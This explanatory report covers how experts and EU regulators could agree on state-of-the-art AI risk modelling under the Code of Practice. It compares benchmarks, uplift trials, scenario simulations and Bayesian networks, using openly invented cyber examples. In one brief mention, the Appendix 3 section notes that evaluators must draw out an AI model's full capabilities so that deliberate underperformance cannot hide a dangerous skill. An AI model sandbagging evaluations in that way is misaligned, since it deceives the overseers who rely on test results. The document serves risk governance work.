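# How Experts Can Agree on State-of-the-Art AI Risk Models and Evidence, and How Regulators Can Use That Agreement

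## What has to be agreed, and why the question arose

AI risk assessment means working out what harm an AI system could cause, how likely that harm is and how severe it would be. For the most capable systems, assessors focus on a few extreme dangers: large cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and people losing control of the system. The companies that build these systems have mostly chosen their own assessment methods. Regulators increasingly want them to use "state of the art" methods, but no authority has settled which methods those are, so experts have to reach some form of agreement on them.

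### Two teams, two answers

Suppose a developer has trained a new AI model and must work out whether releasing it would raise the risk of serious cyberattacks. It gives the question to two competent teams, which take different approaches. The case is invented, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares these approaches as two leading proposals in the field.

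Both teams start from a risk model, which is an explicit, step-by-step account of how an AI capability could lead to harm. (The risk model is separate from the AI model being assessed.) *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Criminal groups of moderate means attack small and medium-sized firms with ransomware, and AI helps them harvest email addresses, write the malware and compose convincing phishing messages. Each step now takes less skill and time, so there are more attacks, more of them succeed, and the firms lose more money.

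Team A breaks this story into parts and puts a number on each: how many groups try, how often they try, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage follows. It starts with the baseline risk, which is the risk if attackers made little or no use of AI. This could be estimated from ransomware losses in the years before chatbots. Next it runs capability benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored by a program or a rubric. Cybench and BountyBench are two common ones for cyber skills. To convert benchmark scores into probabilities that an attack succeeds, Team A uses expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining and combining experts' estimates of uncertain quantities. For example, a facilitator might ask ten security specialists how much more often a gang would get malware past a firm's defences with an AI model that scores this well. Each specialist would give a best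 guess and a range. A computer simulation then combines all the ranges into a single range for yearly damage in euros.

Team B draws a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that feed into it. The diagram includes both attackers' abilities and defenders' countermeasures, and its output is the probability that harm crosses a set threshold. Team B has little trust in benchmarks and prefers uplift studies, experiments that compare how well people do a task with and without AI help. For example, novice hackers might attempt an intrusion challenge, with only half of them allowed to use the AI model. Team B also measures the change from the developer's previous AI model, which attackers can already use, rather than from a world without AI.

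Team A reports a steep rise in risk and Team B reports hardly any. They could differ this much just because they measure the rise from different starting points. Suppose both teams estimate expected damage at €10 million a year without AI, €21 million with the previous AI model in circulation, and €24 million with the new one. Damage has then more than doubled compared with the baseline risk but grown by about 14 per cent compared with the previous AI model, and both figures are correct. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers also use different starting points in practice. They compare with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own last AI model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that when the comparison point keeps changing, total risk can climb across the industry without anyone noticing. The two teams' different structures and evidence could widen the gap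 between their answers, and because one answer is in euros and the other is a probability, even measuring that gap takes extra work.

### What the Code of Practice requires

If the developer sells in the European Union, it will want to know which team's work would satisfy the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) sets out what companies commit to when they sign. It covers models with "systemic risk", which under the EU's AI Act means large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025), companies may show in other ways that they comply with the Act, and the Commission could begin to enforce the Act's rules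 for such models in August 2026.

*Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial web edition by one of the vice-chairs, reproduces the clauses relevant to the two teams, though the official PDF takes precedence. Under Measure 3.2, signatories must conduct "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations". The Measure lists example methods, including question sets, benchmarks, adversarial testing, simulations and uplift studies, and also requires open-ended testing that might reveal unexpected behaviour. Team A's benchmarks and Team B's uplift study are both on the list, which the Measure does not rank.

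Measure 3.3 requires signatories to "use at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods", build on the risk scenarios they have already developed, and take into account the information they have gathered. It does not name a method. The glossary describes risk modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a risk might materialise, which could be a chain of attack steps or a Bayesian network. Measure 3.4, on estimating probability and severity, also requires the state of the art but allows almost any format, including a label such as "moderate", a grid of likelihood and impact, or a percentage range paired with a range in euros.

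Appendix 3 adds detail on evaluations, which need internal validity (the result is accurate within the test, without flaws such as too small a sample or test questions that leaked into the training data), external validity (the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test) and reproducibility. Evaluators must also practise state-of-the-art "model elicitation" (unrelated to eliciting experts' views), which means drawing out everything the AI model can do, so that poor prompting or deliberate underperformance does not hide a dangerous skill. Their effort must at least match what the attackers in the scenario could make. According to Zacherl's text, at least 20 business days is an appropriate period for most evaluations, and independent outside evaluators must also test the AI model, with some exceptions.

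The European Union's web page (2025) says the chapter "outlines concrete state-of-the-art practices" for managing systemic risks. That is a fair description of what it says on staffing, time and outside testing, but it is hard to defend for risk modelling. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code calls for state-of-the-art methods without defining them, and they see no consensus on what those methods are. Samwald and colleagues concede in a recital that determining the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge". The glossary places the state of the art at the forefront of the field, beyond best practice. That is a legal test in its own right, but it does not settle the choice between Team A and Team B. Measure 10.1 leaves that choice to the company. The company must keep track of its reasons for relying on a particular state-of-the-art method and give them to the AI Office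 on request, and someone must then judge whether those reasons are good enough.

Jackson and colleagues also find this gap outside Europe, in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, and in the safety commitments that developers made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit.

Older industries developed methods for modelling risk. In the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which Jackson and colleagues take as an inspiration, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined the estimates. This works when engineers can list in advance how a machine fails. That is harder for general-purpose AI, which operates in open-ended settings and changes in ability from one release to the next, while attackers and defenders both adapt. The catastrophes at issue have also never happened, so nobody can check a forecast against past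 cases, the way an insurer can check a flood model against past floods.

### Four things to agree on

A meeting between Team A and Team B could be about the criteria for a good method, the method itself, the weight a kind of evidence deserves, or the final risk estimate. Whoever runs the meeting needs to keep these four questions separate, because agreement on one settles little about the next.

Criteria are probably the easiest to agree on. Both teams would accept that a good method traces each step from capability to harm, shows its uncertainty and allows an outsider to repeat the work, and much of Appendix 3 is agreement of this kind. But desirable qualities can conflict. A more detailed risk model captures more of the dependencies between events but needs more data, and Jackson and colleagues report scepticism at their workshop of 22 experts about whether the extra detail is worth having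 while data are so scarce. Two teams using the same criteria can therefore choose different methods if one cares most about realism and the other about robustness. They may also need different risk models for different uses, such as checking whether risk has crossed a threshold or finding out which safeguard helps most.

Suppose they do agree to use Team A's chain. It includes the probability that a phishing message works, but no rule for how far a benchmark score should change that probability. Jackson and colleagues describe benchmarks as most useful for showing whether a capability exists, and as weak evidence of how likely or how damaging its use would be. Uplift studies involve real people, but novices in an experiment differ from a ransomware gang. Incident records come from real attacks, but the common trackers of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a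 part. Experts can share all of these reservations and still discount the evidence by very different amounts.

Experts who agree on the weights can still reach different estimates, because small differences multiply along the chain. Suppose an attack has five steps that must all succeed. A specialist who gives each step a 60 per cent chance estimates about 8 per cent for the whole attack (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08), while one who gives each step 70 per cent estimates about 17 per cent (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17), so a difference of ten points per step roughly doubles the estimate. This calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. An AI model that is good at writing malware, for example, is likely to be good at evading detection too.

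Experts can also agree on a result while agreeing on little else. Jackson and colleagues regard convergence between risk models with different assumptions as grounds for more confidence, and they suggest that agreement on rankings may matter more for decisions than accurate totals. If both teams' risk models rank one safeguard above another, the developer knows which to put in place first, even without an accurate estimate of the damage in euros.

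Measures 3.2 to 3.4 apply the phrase "state of the art" to methods, not to the estimates they produce. A panel of experts could therefore accept both teams' methods without endorsing either result. The AI Office could also find that a company had used a proper method and still dispute its estimate.

### Which disagreements experts can settle

Disagreement is only one reason why AI risk assessment falls short. Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation, and sorted 39 open problems into three categories. Eight reflect a lack of scientific or technical consensus. Nineteen reflect a conflict with established risk management, the standards and habits that safety-critical industries developed over decades. The other 12 are failures of implementation, where there is consensus and no conflict with established risk management, but practice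 lags behind. Five of the eight consensus problems fall in risk analysis, the stage to which Measures 3.2 to 3.4 belong.

Experts have not agreed, for example, on how to make a risk model comprehensive enough, including how risks affect each other, when there is little historical data. AI companies also depart from established practice in how they decide that a risk is acceptable. Safety engineers set a limit on harm. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing may have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. AI companies mostly set limits on capability instead, so safeguards start when a model can do a certain thing, and the limits don't specify how likely or severe the harm would be. Other problems are in implementation. The Code requires a safety margin for errors in the assessment, but Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often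 leave it out. Companies also apply their capability limits in different ways, which makes their decisions hard for outsiders to compare.

Coordinating experts is the natural remedy for missing consensus, but it can resolve only part of the problem. Jackson and colleagues sort questions by whether they stem from missing data, conceptual disagreement or institutional constraints. A panel can settle what counts as a complete enough set of attack scenarios, because that is partly a convention, but data about attacks that nobody has seen has to come from experiments. Resolving conflicts with established risk management takes experts from both fields, and standards bodies to write down what those experts agree on. A panel can do little about implementation, because if companies know that they should add a safety margin and do not, another statement from experts will change little without incentives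 or enforcement.

Consensus may matter more than the count of eight suggests. Ziosi and colleagues call their list illustrative, and they caution that an area with few listed problems may be one that nobody understands well enough to state its problems. Some of their labels are also open to dispute. For example, they treat the coexistence of different ways to measure risk as an implementation problem, although there is no shared baseline to implement. This includes the different comparison points that divided Team A and Team B. A panel that only chose a baseline would remove much of the two teams' disagreement.

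## The test a method must pass to count as state of the art

### Who has to accept a practice

The Code's glossary, as Zacherl reproduces it, defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". It defines best practice separately as the processes, measures, methodologies, methods and techniques "accepted amongst providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" as those that "best assess and mitigate systemic risks at any given point in time".

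Providers have to accept a practice before it counts as best practice. The chairs who drafted the chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these obligations, so a handful of competitors could create a best practice by agreeing on it. A state-of-the-art method has to be at the forefront, ahead of what providers accept, but the glossary doesn't specify who decides whether it is.

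This matters because some Measures are stricter than others. Where the Code requires only something "appropriate", such as a suitable number of risk scenarios, the glossary allows a company to use best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Where the Code requires "at least" the state of the art, as it does for evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimation, a method does not qualify just because other providers accept it.

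Under a literal reading of the definition, the best method in existence would stop being state of the art once every provider adopted it, because it would then be best practice and could no longer go beyond it. A company should not fail the test because its competitors use the same good method. A recital (an introductory clause that guides how to read the Measures) supports a more sensible reading, since it ties all interpretation to the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. On that reading, a widely accepted method can still be state of the art, but wide acceptance is not enough to make it so.

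Under the first recital, companies will often have to adopt at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. Suppose a new AI model fails even the easiest tasks in a cyber test, which any useful assistant to an attacker would have to manage. Its developer may not need a Bayesian network to conclude that the model adds nothing to large-scale attacks. But a low score conclusively rules out the risk only if the evaluators brought out everything the model can do and the harm depends on the skill they tested. If the score is ambiguous or alarming, the company still needs state-of-the-art methods.

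### The three steps in German law

European legislators have used the phrase "state of the art" for years without giving it a standard definition. Schmitz (2022), in *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of 'State of the Art'*, finds it in EU rules on network security, data protection, medical devices and machinery. The vagueness is deliberate, because a law that fixed a particular level of technology would soon be out of date. Schmitz proposes defining the phrase with a three-step scale from the German Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978).

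The case concerned a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. A farmer who owned land within a mile of the site sued to have its licence revoked, and the court had to decide whether the Atomic Energy Act was too vague. The Act allowed a licence only if the applicant took every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. The court upheld this wording. It reasoned that rigid rules would hold back technical development and safety, while open terms let agencies and courts adjust the standard as knowledge grows. It then compared three terms a legislature could choose.

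The least demanding standard is "generally accepted rules of technology". A technique meets it if it has been proven in practice and most experts accept it, even if better techniques exist. An agency or court only has to find out what most practising technicians think. Published technical standards, such as Germany's DIN norms, make this easier because they are presumed to state the accepted rules until someone shows otherwise. The drawback, as the court saw, is that these rules lag behind developing technology.

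"State of the art" is the middle step. A technique no longer needs general recognition or confirmation in practice. Schmitz equates this step with at least the best technique available to the operator, and says a technique usually reaches this step when it is mature enough to enter the market. Agencies and courts have a harder job here because they have to enter the technicians' disputes themselves rather than count opinions.

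The top step is the "state of science and technology", which the Atomic Energy Act used. It covers the latest scientific knowledge, including knowledge that no one can yet put into practice. Even this step does not require absolute certainty. The court let authorities license a reactor despite a residual risk, but the worse the possible harm, the less likely it must be.

The court's account of the steps covers what authorities must find out, so we have to infer who must prove what. On the lowest step, the burden seems to fall on whoever challenges an accepted practice, which the presumption for DIN norms makes explicit. On the top step, the Act's wording suggests that the applicant must show it has taken every precaution known to science. On the middle step, the burden is probably shared. A company cannot rely on custom and has to justify its technique, while an authority that thinks a better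 one exists should be able to name it and show that it is available. The Code fits this pattern, since Measure 10.1 requires companies to keep a record of their reasons for choosing a method.

Schmitz argues that the scale also works for EU law because it is abstract. Nothing in it depends on reactors, so lawyers can apply it to any technology. This is a reason to borrow the scale, but a German ruling does not bind EU courts. The wording of EU law also does not always match the scale. In *The AI Act, Cybersecurity and the State of the Art*, Schmitz points out that the proposal for the AI Act referred to the "generally acknowledged state of the art" for high-risk AI systems, which mixed the lowest step with the middle one.

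The middle step is the better match for the Code's definition, even though the definition lacks that qualifier and "the forefront of relevant research" might suggest the top step. The glossary leaves room for "more innovative" methods beyond the state of the art. The choice would matter to both teams in the earlier example. On the top step, every provider could have to use a newly published design for a Bayesian network at once, even if nobody had the data to fill it in, whereas on the middle step they would have to use it only when they could.

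### Three criteria for judging a method

The scale locates the state of the art but gives no procedure for recognising it. Eder, Oueslati and colleagues propose one in a policy memo, *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), which the group discussed in draft at a workshop in October 2025. Under their proposal, scholars, civil society and independent experts test claims about methods, and provider practice alone does not decide what is state of the art. According to The Future Society's summary under the same title (2026), anyone, including a provider, can advance the forefront if the claim is robust. The summary lists peer review, independent reproduction and expert elicitation as examples of ways to show robustness. The memo would have the AI Office assess claims and keep a register of accepted measures. It also sets out three criteria, which the group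 traces to precedents in EU law.

A method is available if providers can feasibly adopt it. A documented run on an advanced AI model would be good evidence of this, especially with instructions that another company could follow. A paper that only sketches a method would not be enough. Schmitz treats availability in data protection and network security law as objective. The technique must be available on the market in general, and an individual company's resources do not count at this stage. By that logic, an AI developer could not call a method unavailable because it had hired too few evaluators. It might have a stronger case if the only usable tool belonged to a competitor that offered it on abusive terms, which Schmitz also considers.

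A state-of-the-art method must be proportionate. The Future Society describes a proportionate measure as one on the best frontier of effectiveness and burden, meaning that no other measure achieves more for the same burden, or as much for less. Where a risk is high or uncertain, the precautionary principle justifies a more demanding method despite the greater burden. To show that its method is proportionate, a company would need to compare it with alternatives, for example by measuring how many dangerous capabilities two tests detect and how much staff time each takes.

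Such comparisons are scarce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that evidence on how well AI risk management practices work in the real world is limited. A company can usually measure what a method costs, but the benefit remains a matter of opinion, so it is easier to argue against an expensive method than for one. The precautionary principle corrects for this only if the people applying the criterion take that principle seriously.

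Verifiability requires that people other than the provider be able to examine the claims. This takes clear documentation and, for empirical tests, reproducible results. The Code's glossary lists suitable evidence for evaluations: successful peer review, reproduction by independent third parties, or a secure release of test data, code and elicitation techniques to the AI Office. It defines independent outsiders as those with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) covers benchmarks and uplift studies from design to documentation. A reviewer could use it as a checklist, though its suggestions are preliminary.

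A method can be available and verifiable but still mediocre. Of the three criteria, only proportionality compares a method with its alternatives, so the idea of a "forefront" depends almost entirely on the criterion with the weakest evidence.

### Where the criteria conflict

Suppose a developer writes a test of whether an AI model can guide someone through the hardest steps of producing a pathogen. If the developer publishes the questions, attackers learn which steps matter, and the answers may end up in the training data of later models. But if the developer keeps the questions secret, other developers can't adopt the test and outsiders can't check it.

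The Future Society proposes partial disclosure to solve the first of these problems. If sharing a method would create a security risk or spoil the method, a provider may reveal only part of it and still meet the availability criterion. Verifiability needs a separate solution, and the Code contains most of one. Companies must give the AI Office a Model Report setting out the risk assessment for each model, and may redact only what national security laws require. They may also remove sensitive material from the public summary. A few vetted specialists could therefore rerun the secret test, while everyone else learned how the developer wrote and graded the questions and how well human experts scored.

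This preserves scrutiny but leaves it to very few people. Eder and colleagues want the wider expert community to establish the state of the art, yet for the most dangerous capabilities most of that community would have to trust the few with access. The exception for national security could keep a test even from the AI Office. Another option is a proxy evaluation, which the Code lists for classified material. The developer tests the model on a harmless task that needs similar skills and publishes that test instead. The developer then has to show that success on the harmless task predicts success on the dangerous one, which may be hard without revealing the dangerous task.

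Verifiability can also conflict with proportionality. An outside team can repeat an automated test at little cost, but repeating a laboratory trial could double the cost. Strictly requiring reproduction would therefore favour cheap automated tests, even where an expensive trial reveals more about real harm. Outsiders could instead audit an expensive trial's protocol and raw data, and repeat the trial in full only when a major decision depends on the result.

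When the danger is great and every usable method is poor, the precautionary principle favours a stronger method than any available. A company can then meet the state of the art and still know little about the risk. The Code's safety margin helps in this case, and it should be larger the weaker the best available method is.

### Whether provider practice should set the standard

Some readers will think that Eder and colleagues give outsiders too much say. Providers hold the models, including unreleased versions and versions with few safeguards. They know how long an evaluation takes, how much computing power it uses and how often it breaks. An academic may propose an elegant method that nobody could run in the weeks before a release. Provider practice is also easier to observe than expert opinion. The AI Office could read what providers publish to see what most of them do, much as a German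 court looks for the majority view among technicians. Providers would then know in advance what the law required.

There is some evidence that industry practice is substantial enough for this. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* compares companies' own documents with the Code's measures, and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures in 16 commitments. (The final chapter has ten commitments, so the numbering appears to come from an earlier draft.) If only 5 to 15 companies fall under the rules, five is a considerable share, and is evidence against the idea that the Code's drafters ignored what companies do when they wrote the requirements.

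But the study gives a precedent for each measure and does not assess how well companies carry it out. It also explicitly excludes legal compliance from its scope. Five companies may all write that they test for cyber risk when one runs a thorough trial and another runs a short quiz. Even an accurate description of a widespread practice would not show that the practice works, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little real-world evidence on whether such practices do.

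Providers' practice also cannot set a standard for a risk that few of them address. The Code names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, no company framework at the time of writing dealt comprehensively with all four. Anthropic's policy did not address manipulation, and Meta's framework left out loss of control.

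Providers' incentives are another reason not to let their acceptance define the state of the art. Schmitz observes that industry associations that propose security standards have an interest in getting their own best practice approved, that they may not disclose their criteria, and that best practice need not amount to the state of the art. The danger is greater in AI because there are so few providers, and they could keep an expensive method out of the standard by not adopting it. Defining the state of the art as accepted provider practice would also conflict with the text of the Code, which distinguishes the state of the art from best practice.

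Given these objections, acceptance by providers should not be sufficient. Their knowledge is still needed, because availability and half of proportionality depend on facts that often only providers have. Outside experts also have their own interests. Anna Wisakanto, a co-author of the memo, led the development of a method for assessing AI risk that Jackson and colleagues, including Wisakanto, call robust and defensible. This is not improper, since the people who know a young field best tend to be the ones building its methods, but it means that a panel of outside experts needs the same conflict-of-interest rules as a panel of company staff. It is sounder for providers to submit evidence on feasibility and cost, and for people without a stake in the result to judge it.

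### Three methods under the criteria

Three methods that a developer might put forward are a public cyber benchmark, a laboratory uplift trial that tests novices on biological procedures and that the developer repeats for every release, and a risk model that an expert panel fills in with numbers. The verdicts below are one reasonable application of the criteria, and Eder and colleagues might disagree with some of them.

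| Method | Availability | Proportionality | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public cyber benchmark | Pass | Pass for screening, fail as the sole evidence of a serious risk | Pass, if the test questions have not leaked |
| Laboratory uplift trial for every release | Pass for a single trial, doubtful for every release | Fail as a general rule, pass after a large rise in capability | Pass with an audited protocol and data |
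| Risk model filled in by an expert panel | Pass | Provisional pass | Pass for the procedure, open for the numbers |

The benchmark is the easiest to adopt and check, because any provider can download it and outsiders can rerun it on a released model. But since the questions are public, a model trained on them may score well without having the skill, so a reproducible score can still be wrong. The benchmark is easy enough to run on every version, and a very low score may help a provider use the exception for risks that it can conclusively rule out. After a high score, other evidence is needed, because the benchmark measures a skill rather than the likelihood or severity of harm.

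One laboratory trial is clearly feasible, but requiring one for every release is a problem. If a trial takes five months and the developer releases a model every three, each result will arrive after the next model is already on the market. The Code does not require a new trial each time. Companies need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate, and they may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one if, among other conditions, it scores no higher on light benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities. But after a large jump in a model's biological skill, the expense of a new trial is justified as a precaution, because the old trial no longer describes the new model and the possible harm is extreme.

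The panel's risk model draws on established techniques. Jackson and colleagues describe FAIR, a cybersecurity framework that breaks risk into parts and recombines them much as Team A did. FAIR was designed for human attackers with fairly stable abilities, so a panel would have to adapt it, though nothing prevents a provider from doing so. A panel is also likely to cost less than a laboratory trial, and the risk model is the only one of the three methods that produces the estimate of probability and severity that Measure 3.4 requires. The risk model passes on proportionality only provisionally, because nobody can yet show that its estimates are accurate, and Jackson and colleagues note that well-calibrated numbers are difficult to get from experts.

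Verifiability is the hardest test for the panel to pass. An outsider can inspect the questions, the anonymised answers and the structure of the risk model, and rerun the simulation. But these checks don't show whether a 30 per cent chance of success should have been 10 per cent. The Future Society counts expert elicitation as one way to validate a claim, but here the claim is itself an expert judgement, so a second opinion from similar people adds little. A separately recruited panel that hadn't seen the first panel's answers would be a better check. If the two ranges barely overlapped, the developer would know that its estimate depended heavily on whom it had asked.

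Whether a method counts as state of the art depends on its use, so an expert group would have to specify the risk, the size of the change in capability and the question the method is supposed to answer. Simply declaring "uplift trials" or "benchmarks" to be state of the art would give the AI Office little to work with. For cyber risk, for instance, the group might accept a benchmark for routine updates but require a fuller risk model once the benchmark score passed a stated level.

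## The risk models experts have to choose between

Experts deciding which risk modelling methods count as state of the art have four main candidates. Scenario-based simulation estimates the yearly damage from a set of attacks. A Bayesian network estimates how likely it is that risk has crossed a threshold. Banded assessment sorts many risks into broad classes. A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough to use. These methods produce different kinds of output, so the experts need to know how each one works before they can compare them.

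### From attack scenarios to yearly damage

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) introduced the six-step scenario-based method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They developed it by modeling cyberattacks and intend it for all four risks named in the Code, but not for diffuse harms such as job losses.

Modellers start by choosing scenarios, each of which combines an actor, a target and a type of attack. The classifications Murray and colleagues use give 560 combinations for cyber risk alone. Modellers drop implausible ones, such as hobbyist hackers attacking well-guarded defence targets, keep those that resemble past attacks, and include some where AI could help a great deal. This favours familiar attacks over new ones, such as an AI agent spreading a worm through self-driving cars. Murray and colleagues accept the bias because they expect new kinds of attack to make up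 a fairly small part of the risk over 12 months, an assumption that needs checking every year.

The second step, decomposition, breaks each scenario into the four factors that Team A used in the opening example:

expected yearly damage = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

Modellers count actors and attempts separately because AI could lead more people to attack and also let each of them attack more often. They usually split the probability of success into steps of the attack that are small enough for an expert to estimate. With smaller steps, modellers can see where a safeguard would help most. But they also have to specify particular ways of attacking, and they will miss some that an expert would have allowed for in a single overall estimate.

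The third step estimates the baseline risk from historical attack rates, case studies and incident reports. In an invented ransomware scenario, 100 groups each make five attempts a year, 4 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success costs $2 million. That makes 20 successful attacks and $40 million in losses a year. The 4 per cent could be the combined chance of getting through three stages. Attackers first get into a firm's network through phishing (25 per cent) or a software flaw (20 per cent). Their chance of getting in by at least one route is 1 − (0.75 × 0.80), or 40 per cent. They then have a 20 per cent chance of avoiding detection and a 50 per cent chance of locking the firm's files, so their overall chance of success is 0.40 × 0.20 × 0.50, or 4 per cent.

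An expert reviews each baseline. To test this check, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the 12 probabilities in one risk model, along with the reasons given for them, before sending it to a reviewer. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved one reviewer and three planted errors, and errors in a real risk model may be subtler. The step also works differently for loss of control, which has no baseline in a world without AI.

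Next, modellers choose key risk indicators, which are measurable results that give indirect evidence about quantities in the risk model. Murray and colleagues use benchmarks because they are cheap to run on any AI model, while an uplift study covers only one AI model and soon goes out of date. They look for benchmarks that researchers accept, that the best AI models have not yet mastered, and whose tasks resemble steps in the attack.

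The fifth step estimates uplift, the increase that AI causes in each factor. A panel of experts estimates, for example, how likely a criminal group would be to develop a piece of malware if a certain benchmark task were the hardest its AI model could solve. Their answers for about five tasks of increasing difficulty form a curve, which modellers can use to find a value for any AI model whose benchmark score they know.

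If AI doubles the success rate of phishing to 50 per cent in the ransomware example, the chance of getting in rises to 1 − (0.50 × 0.80), or 60 per cent, and the overall chance of success rises from 4 to 6 per cent. Doubling the phishing success rate raises the overall chance by only half, because some attackers would have got in through the software flaw anyway. If AI also brings the number of groups to 130 and the attempts per group to eight, expected damage is 130 × 8 × 0.06 × $2 million, or $124.8 million a year.

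This is 3.12 times the baseline, with increases by a factor of 1.3 for actors, 1.6 for attempts and 1.5 for the success rate. Attempts contribute most, so limiting automated attacks looks like the best place to start. However, the dollar increase can't be divided among the three factors in the same way. Returning attempts to their old level would save $46.8 million, compared with $41.6 million for the success rate and $28.8 million for the number of actors. These savings add up to $117.2 million, more than the total increase of $84.8 million, because the factors multiply and each saving shrinks once another safeguard is in place.

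The last step combines the experts' ranges, as Team A did. Modellers first fit a distribution to each range. For quantities such as the number of actors, its average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6, so fitted values of 50, 90 and 190 groups give an average of 100. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws one value from each distribution, calculates the yearly damage, and repeats this many times. The results form a distribution of yearly damage, which a developer can use to state, for example, the probability that damage exceeds $100 million.

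Murray and colleagues warn that this distribution is probably too narrow when a few attacks cause most of the harm, because experts give a range for the average rather than for individual attacks. If one in 1,000 successful attacks caused $1 billion in damage, it would add $1 million to the average damage per successful attack, but an expert thinking about typical attacks could easily leave it out. They recommend modelling such extremes separately.

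### Results from nine cyber risk models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, including ransomware and the disruption of infrastructure. It took the attack steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and used Cybench and BountyBench as indicators.

In seven of the nine risk models, the best AI systems of the time raised total risk above the baseline. Risk was significantly higher still for a hypothetical AI system that could reliably do every task in the two benchmarks. The curves stop at that point, so they can't reflect any further improvement in AI. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, so the comparisons within and between risk models are more useful.

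They found that all four factors contributed to the rise across the scenarios, with no single main driver. Neither low-skilled nor high-skilled attackers consistently gained more from AI, so a safeguard aimed only at novices would miss part of the increase. Of the 14 tactics in the catalogue, three gained more than the rest: initial access, execution (running malicious code) and impact (such as locking or destroying data). But the gains also varied a lot within each tactic.

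The estimates are very uncertain, especially for the most capable AI. Experts disagreed much more about the numbers of actors and attempts and the amount of damage than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100 per cent. Their estimates of uplift also varied more as the benchmark tasks got harder. Human experts estimated uplift for only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, AI models acting as experts made the estimates, and one human expert checked them for implausible values. The finding of uplift in seven scenarios is therefore a reason to investigate further, but weak evidence of how much damage AI will do.

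### When steps share a cause

Multiplying probabilities is safe only if the modeller accounts for what the steps have in common. Suppose two steps of an attack each succeed 20 per cent of the time if a firm's security software recognises AI-written malware, and 80 per cent of the time if it doesn't. Nobody knows whether it does, and the modeller treats the two cases as equally likely. Each step then has an average success rate of 50 per cent, and multiplying the averages gives a 25 per cent chance that both succeed. But both steps depend on the same software, so the chance that both succeed is either 4 per cent (0.2²) or 64 per cent (0.8²), which averages 34 per cent.

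The gap widens in longer attacks. With five such steps, assuming independence gives about 3 per cent, when the correct answer is about 16 per cent. If the attacker needs only one of two routes to work, assuming independence gives an estimate that is too high, 75 per cent instead of 66 per cent. So a modeller can't correct for hidden dependence by rounding every estimate up.

Murray and colleagues deal with part of this problem. In their method, experts estimate the success rate of each step assuming the earlier ones succeeded, and each run of the simulation takes all its values from one expert. If one expert puts both rates at 20 per cent and another puts both at 80 per cent, their method gives the correct 34 per cent, while averaging the experts' estimates first would give 25 per cent.

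They leave out other links to keep the calculation manageable, such as the likelihood that more attackers will try when attacks succeed more often. Leaving out a link can also change the damage estimate. If the baseline in the ransomware example were equally likely to be 50 groups with a 2 per cent success rate or 150 groups with a 6 per cent success rate, the averages would still be 100 groups and 4 per cent. But yearly damage would be $10 million or $90 million, which averages $50 million instead of $40 million.

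### A Bayesian network for risk thresholds

A Bayesian network can include a shared cause as a separate event that influences several others. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such networks to judge whether AI has pushed cyber risk past an intolerable level. Murray and colleagues also arrange their attack steps in a Bayesian network before running the simulation, so the two methods share some mathematics. They differ mainly in their output. Murray and colleagues estimate damage, while the final variable in Jackson and colleagues' network could have states such as "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable", each with a probability.

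To build the network, modellers break a threshold down into variables they can measure. Each variable is a node with a few possible states, whose probabilities add up to 100 per cent. Arrows show which nodes influence which, and every node with an incoming arrow has a table of conditional probabilities. Jackson and colleagues sketch a network for phishing that ends with an employee opening a malicious email. A simplified version, with invented numbers, needs only one small table for the probability that the employee opens it:

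| | Weak email filter | Strong email filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary message | 15% | 5% |
| Expert-level message | 40% | 10% |

If AI writes expert-level messages half the time and 60 per cent of firms have strong filters, the employee has a 15.5 per cent chance of opening the email. If new tests show that AI always writes at expert level, the chance rises to 22 per cent. Modellers can also work backwards from the outcome. Under the original figures, a malicious email that an employee has opened has a 71 per cent chance of being expert-level. Modellers can also use the model to test policies. For example, strong filters at every firm would cut the original 15.5 per cent chance to 7.5 per cent.

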